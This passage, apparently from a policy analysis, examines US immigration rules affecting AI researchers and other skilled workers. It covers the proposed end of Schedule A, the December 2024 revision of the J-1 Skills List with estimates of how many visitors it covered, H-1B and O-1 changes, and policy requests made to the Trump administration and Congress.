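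Rahman reports that the Labor Department says it is ending Schedule A because it "no longer possesses evidence" of a nationwide shortage of nurses or physical therapists. This makes some legal sense, because the statute requires certification by default and the department needs grounds for granting it in advance. But the department had said in the RFI that it had not comprehensively examined the list in about three decades. It also said it lacked good data on how employers used the list, partly because they do not file those cases with the department. It may lack evidence because it failed to collect any. A regular review like the one IFP proposed would have given it grounds to keep nurses on the list or remove them.

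Another federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration, does expect a shortage. Rahman cites its projections that the country will have 8 percent fewer registered nurses than it needs in 2028, with a gap of 24 percent outside metropolitan areas and 5 percent within them. These forecasts of need do not show whether an employer could find a US nurse at the prevailing wage, but they do suggest that the department could have considered limiting the list to rural areas before abolishing it everywhere.

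Hospitals and nursing groups oppose the change. The American Hospital Association says it would add costs and worsen shortages. The American Nurses Association wants nurses to stay on the list, although its president, Jennifer Mensik Kennedy, said the country could not "recruit its way out" of its nursing problems and had to improve retention and working conditions. EPI had similarly argued in 2024 that nurses were leaving because of bad conditions, and that the department should study how three decades on Schedule A had affected the profession.

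The delay would matter more for many nurses than for software developers already working on an H-1B, because a hospital that recruits abroad may have to leave the post empty. Michelle Canero, an immigration lawyer, told Newsweek that hospitals would have to wait more than a year longer to file each nurse's petition. The department was already taking an average of 315 days to review PERM applications in October 2026. It counts about 108,800 PERM applications and 23,800 Schedule A petitions a year, so its caseload would grow by more than a fifth if employers sponsored as many people as before.

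The proposal would also end Group II, which covers people of exceptional ability. Group II is the part of Schedule A that could already help an AI scientist, and the department gave no reason for removing it in its statement about nurses and physical therapists. The strongest researchers could still apply for a national interest waiver, which requires neither an employer nor labor certification. EPI reports that 43 percent of EB-2 petitions in fiscal year 2023 requested this waiver.

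If the department adopts the proposed rule, a later administration that wanted a list based on labor market data would first have to restore Schedule A through a new rulemaking. The existing rules still apply. The public can comment on the proposal until January 19, 2027, and the department would then have to publish a final rule before anything changed. It has proposed a 90-day transition for employers already preparing applications.

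## Exchange visitors, other visas and the limits of executive action

While the Labor Department was collecting comments on Schedule A, the State Department was revising the Skills List, and it finished before Biden left office. Neufeld had singled out that list in Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Agency Response to AI Order Lags Despite Head Start* (2024). He said the executive branch could make a real difference there, because it could keep more researchers by requiring fewer of them to go home.

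### The two-year requirement

The J-1 visa covers 15 kinds of exchange, from camp counseling to university teaching. Visitors covered by the Skills List cannot get a green card or an H-1B until they have spent two years in their home country. Mehta and Box (2023) note in *Will the Immigration Provisions in the AI Executive Order Bring Meaningful Change* that waivers are available only on narrow grounds, such as persecution at home or exceptional hardship to an American spouse or child.

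Congress at first applied the requirement to everyone on a J-1. According to *Expelling Excellence* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2024), Congress narrowed the rule in 1970. Representative Peter Rodino argued that it was unreasonable to send people back to places where they could not fully use their abilities, unless letting them stay would hurt their home country. Congress kept the requirement mainly for visitors on government funding and for those whose country was "clearly requiring" their skills. Leading economists of the time broadly agreed that the emigration of skilled workers made the people left behind poorer. One of them, Jagdish Bhagwati, proposed taxing the emigrants to make up for the harm.

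The State Department published the first list in 1972 and based its lists mainly on requests from foreign governments. The department was still using the 2009 version when Biden signed the order.

### How many people the list affected

The government had never said how many skilled visitors the list covered. Clemens and colleagues estimated the number from federal records of about 2.7 million people who began J-1 programs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. For China, India, South Korea, Brazil and Colombia, they had tables that combined country, field and type of program. For every other country, they had only tables that combined two of the three. For example, they could see how many Kenyans were in engineering and how many were research scholars, but not how many were both.

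They therefore used a visitor's field as a stand-in for skill. If nearly everyone in a field was a student, scholar, teacher, specialist, trainee or intern, they counted all its visitors as high-skill. Otherwise they counted none. Engineering qualified, with 99.9 percent of its visitors in such programs. Business did not, because 58 percent of its visitors came for summer work travel. The estimate therefore also leaves out business professors. The researchers excluded doctors in clinical training, who must go home under a separate provision.

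They then checked whether the list paired each high-skill field with the visitor's country. Some countries list only certain specialties within a field, and the records do not show a visitor's specialty. Brazil, for example, lists mechanical engineering but not metallurgical engineering. They calculated the low end of each estimate by assuming that none of these uncertain cases were on the list, and the high end by assuming that all were. The method's estimates were close to the true numbers for the five countries with complete tables.

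| Fiscal year | High-skill J-1 visitors | Covered by the 2009 list | Covered by the proposed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 119,078 | 45,468–53,900 | 4,273–4,294 |
| 2021 | 38,650 | 12,058–15,885 | 3,293 |
| 2023 | 92,022 | 30,308–40,086 | 8,195–8,199 |
| 2014–2023 | 996,240 | 352,182–437,295 | 43,521–43,574 |

The list covered an average of 35,000 to 44,000 high-skill visitors a year, a figure lowered by the pandemic. From 2014 to 2019, the average was roughly 45,000 to 55,000.

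These figures count the people who had to go home before settling in the United States. They don't measure how many would have stayed if they could, since many would have left anyway and some got waivers. "High-skill" also includes undergraduates and interns, so the number of AI researchers the list kept out must be far smaller.

The paper's other main finding is that the list had little to do with poverty. On average, the share of visitors it covered rose with their country's income, up to about $10,000 per person, roughly India's level. Bolivia restricted almost every field and Jordan restricted none, although their incomes were about the same. The paper's comparison of Mali and The Gambia seems to be a mistake. Clemens and colleagues say The Gambia restricted no fields, but the State Department listed 35 in a later notice and said they were unchanged from 2009.

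### The brain drain objection

The traditional defense of the list is that poor countries pay to educate engineers and doctors and then lose them to rich ones. Clemens and colleagues reply that the chance to emigrate leads more people to train, and that many of them never leave. They cite Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides, who studied changes in US demand for Philippine nurses and found that for every nurse who moved to the United States, nine more qualified in the Philippines. A study that Clemens coauthored found that new training in Fiji fully replaced the skills lost in a surge of emigration.

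Emigrants can also help their home country from abroad by sending money and by connecting its companies with customers, investors and technology. Clemens and colleagues cite the sociologist AnnaLee Saxenian's case studies of India and Taiwan, where networks of skilled emigrants helped start high-tech export industries.

This evidence shows that not every departure is a loss, but it is a weaker guide to J-1 researchers. The Philippines could train many more nurses when demand rose, but a country with one small university might struggle to replace its computer scientists. Clemens and colleagues accept that emigration can set some countries back, but they consider this the exception.

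The revision they tested allows for such cases. Michael Clemens had designed it with the economist William Kerr, without Neufeld. It would assign each country a set of fields according to its income:

- Low-income countries would list health and education workers, along with specialists in engineering, infrastructure and agriculture.
- Lower-middle-income countries would list mainly health and education workers.
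- Upper-middle-income countries would list only the most specialized health workers.

Small countries and those with high levels of skilled emigration would move to a broader set of fields, while countries with strong universities or few skilled emigrants would move to a narrower one.

Clemens and colleagues calculate that this would have cut the number of people covered by about 90 percent over the decade. In 2023, the cut would have been 73 to 80 percent, because the number covered by the proposed list had almost doubled since 2019. The 2023 figure is probably a better guide to the proposal's effect now. The choice of fields is also hard to reconcile with the evidence, because health workers would stay on the list in every income group, even though the paper's best example of emigration helping a country is about nurses.

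### The list of December 2024

The State Department sent its revised skills list to the White House in March 2024, six months before *Expelling Excellence* appeared, so the paper cannot have prompted the revision. The White House finished its review on November 13 (Kreighbaum 2024, *Exchange Visa 'Skills List' Update Finishes White House Review*), and the new list took effect on December 9.

Under the State Department's *Public Notice of Revised Exchange Visitor Skills List* (2024), a country qualifies for the list if its output per person, adjusted for local prices, is below $7,500. It also qualifies if the figure is between $7,500 and $15,000 and the country is either small or losing many people to emigration. IFP's *Comparing the Countries on the 2009 and 2024 Skills Lists* counts 45 countries that stayed on the list and 37 that came off.

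The department took all five countries with complete data in *Expelling Excellence* off the list, including China and India. Those five countries had accounted for more than half of the high-skill visitors covered by the requirement in 2023, so the department lifted it for at least that many. The change was also retroactive. Visitors who had come from those countries years earlier no longer had to go home first, unless they had received government funding or clinical training.

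For these countries, the department went further than Clemens and Kerr had proposed. Their version would still have covered 762 visitors from the five countries in 2023, many of them health workers from India. The department did much less for the countries that stayed on the list, because it left their fields unchanged since 2009. Of those 45 countries, 43 still list all of computer and information sciences, which explicitly includes artificial intelligence, so an AI researcher from Nigeria or Kenya still has to go home for two years. The Philippines also lists computing, but not nursing.

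The order asked the department to consider new criteria for skills as well as countries, including skills "critical to the United States". The department wrote criteria only for countries, and it seems to have applied them only to countries already listed. Afghanistan, one of the paper's examples of a low-income country, is missing from the new list, while Malawi is on it with nearly every field. Some of the arbitrariness that Clemens and colleagues criticized therefore remains. Mehta and Box had worried that a new list might force more scholars to leave, but that did not happen.

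The department did not take public comments, because it regards the list as a matter of foreign affairs. That made the change quicker than a new Schedule A would have been, but a later administration could put China or India back on the list just as quickly. The Trump administration had not done so by August 2026, when the State Department's *Exchange Visitor Skills List* page still showed the 2024 version as the one in effect. The department plans to review the list every three years, so the next review is due in December 2027.

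By 2026, other rules were making it harder for these visitors to stay. In May, USCIS announced it would let people apply for green cards from inside the country "only in extraordinary circumstances", as EY's *USCIS announces new policy designed to limit Adjustment of Status* (2026) reports. The order had asked Homeland Security to consider making such applications easier. After lobbying by technology companies, the administration allowed exemptions for people who bring economic benefits or serve the national interest, according to IBTimes UK's *An Unreported Lobbying Blitz Allegedly Made Trump Reverse His Own Immigration Policy* (2026). Many researchers might qualify, but each exemption would depend on an official's judgment.

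### Other visas

In early 2022, USCIS made O-1A visas and national interest waivers easier to use by explaining how scientists and engineers could qualify. Bloomberg Law reports that O-1 petitions rose by nearly 30 percent that year and waiver petitions by 50 percent. Those increases came before Biden's order, so they are not evidence that it worked.

After the order, USCIS said in an April 2024 fact sheet that it had clarified its policies for O-1, EB-1 and EB-2 applicants and for startup founders. That June, IFP signed a joint letter asking the agency to update its O-1A guidance further. USCIS revised the guidance in January 2025, adding examples of evidence from critical and emerging technologies. The guidance matters because the officers who decide cases follow the agency's policy manual, not executive orders, as the immigration lawyer Noah Klug told Bloomberg Law. Another lawyer, Jason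 Susser, said that even with favorable guidance, officers approved one client and rejected another with a similar record.

National interest waivers have since become harder to get. USCIS issued new guidance on them in January 2025, shortly before Biden left office. *What the New NIW RFEs Are Really Asking For* (2026), a blog post from the immigration lawyers' association AILA, says officers have asked for more evidence since then. National Law Review's *What Recent USCIS Data Means for EB-2 NIW, EB-1A Petitioners* (2026) also finds that scrutiny has increased, although well-documented cases still do well. Chowdhury's *Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?* (2026) reports growing interest in the O-1 as an alternative to the H-1B, and lawyers' warnings about misleading claims on social media.

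Homeland Security had proposed its H-1B rule a week before the order, and the order only directed the department to continue. The proposal required a degree in a field "directly related" to the job. Mehta and Box feared that this would exclude AI specialists, since few universities offered degrees in AI. IFP joined a letter in December 2023 urging USCIS not to narrow the definition, and another in October 2024 asking the department to finish the rule. The final rule, which took effect in January 2025, kept "directly related" but defined it as a logical connection between the degree and the job.

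The Trump administration has since made larger changes to the H-1B program. It gave workers paid more than others in their occupation better odds in the visa lottery, and it imposed a $100,000 fee on new workers entering from abroad. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reports that the government extended the fee through September 2027, though Mehta's blog reports that a federal court ruled against it. Law360's *Feds Propose More Scrutiny For Visa Extension Petitions* describes an October 2026 proposal to drop a regulation that directs officers to defer to earlier approvals when reviewing requests to extend work visas.

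Domestic visa renewal made the least progress. The State Department had announced a pilot for H-1B workers before the order, and ran it from early 2024 until that April. Extending it to the research scholars and students named in the order would have required a new rule. Eleven months after the pilot ended, Neufeld asked the next administration to revive it.

### How much an order could do

Mehta and Box asked whether the immigration provisions would be "window dressing". They thought some provisions could help a great deal, but that AI specialists would still choose other countries if Congress did not provide more visas. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Beyond the AI Executive Order* reached a similar conclusion. It put the queue for employment-based green cards at about 1.3 million people, against an annual limit of 140,000, with no more than 7 percent going to people born in any one country.

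David Bier, who directs immigration studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, told Bloomberg Law in May 2024 that the government might have reached the limit of existing law, "at least within these categories". He meant routes such as the O-1 and the national interest waiver, where USCIS had already loosened its guidance. In the same article, Neufeld said that agencies had little power to open major new routes unless Congress raised the caps, and he called on Congress to "address the talent bottlenecks holding us back".

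Neufeld's two statements in that article are consistent because the State Department could remove a barrier to staying but could not create the green cards that would let people stay permanently. Most of the people released by the Skills List change were from a few large countries, and Indians in particular face some of the longest waits for green cards. The change helped academic science a lot, because a university can hire an Indian researcher on an H-1B without competing for a capped slot. A startup that wanted the same person would usually have to enter the lottery.

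The Skills List changed the legal position of tens of thousands of people, so "window dressing" is too harsh a description of it. The phrase is more accurate for domestic renewal, since a pilot ended after the order and was not expanded.

### Requests to the Trump administration and Congress

In March 2025, Neufeld and the other signatories of *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* asked the Trump administration to use several powers that did not need a vote in Congress. One was "special handling", a form of labor certification that lets an employer rely on its own competitive search and choose the best candidate. In practice, only universities hiring teachers can use it. The signatories wanted the Labor Department to extend it to companies hiring AI scientists with advanced degrees and to universities hiring laboratory researchers. Special handling would be faster than the ordinary process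 but keep a real test of the labor market, which answers part of the Economic Policy Institute's objection to Schedule A.

They also asked the administration to restart domestic visa renewal, so that researchers would not risk months away from work when they traveled. Until 2004, most people renewed their visas inside the United States.

Their most ambitious request was to "recapture" more than 300,000 green cards that Congress had authorized in past years but the government had never issued. That is more than two years' supply at the current limit. Unlike a longer Schedule A, recapturing them would have increased the number of green cards available. The main difficulty is legal authority, and they did not explain in the comment what would allow an agency to issue these green cards now.

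The signatories framed other requests to appeal to an administration worried about China. They proposed "Project Paperclip 2.0", named after the program that brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War. The Defense Department would identify and recruit leading AI researchers, including some at Chinese laboratories.

The Trump administration showed little interest in AI talent as an immigration issue. Kraus (2025) reports in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said nobody on its AI team would work on immigration. When asked about recruiting the best researchers, the science adviser Michael Kratsios talked mostly about training electricians and other skilled workers.

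A year later, Neufeld took a different set of requests to Congress. In *Keeping our Promises*, his testimony to the Joint Economic Committee, he did not mention the order, Schedule A, the Skills List, domestic renewal or unused green cards (Neufeld, 2026). He did return to the recruitment idea, proposing an Office of Talent Assessment that would find and vet top scientists and have 80 green cards a year for them, with more for their families.

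Most of his other proposals also needed legislation. He asked for a limited number of new green cards for the highest-paid qualified applicants, and for conditional green cards for vetted people from allied countries who work on defense technology. He wanted the government to award H-1Bs by pay, which he estimated would raise the program's economic value by 88 percent over ten years without adding visas. The new lottery compares workers' pay only with that of others in their occupation, so an experienced acupuncturist earning $68,000 has better odds than a young pediatric surgeon earning $260,000.

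Neufeld argued that pay is objective and hard to fake. Pay is a much simpler test than the Help Wanted Index, but it leaves out spillovers. This is less of a problem for AI researchers at large companies, who are among the best-paid employees anywhere, than for university scientists. University researchers do not need capped H-1Bs, but they would have to compete with those companies' staff for the new green cards.

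He was also concerned about the $100,000 fee. Between 2017 and 2022, universities, research hospitals and other employers exempt from the H-1B cap recruited about 14,000 people with PhDs and 5,000 physicians from abroad, and he thought the fee would probably have blocked them. The fee did not apply to international students already in the country, whom he called the main source of talent.

In October 2026, Homeland Security proposed a fee that would affect those students too. O'Brien (2026), a colleague of Neufeld's at IFP, explains in *Closing America's Front Door* that universities would pay $70,000 when they first recommended a graduate for temporary work authorization and $30,000 for an extension. He expects the fee to nearly end the program. If he is right, far fewer graduates would stay long enough for an employer to sponsor them, whatever Congress did about H-1Bs and green cards.
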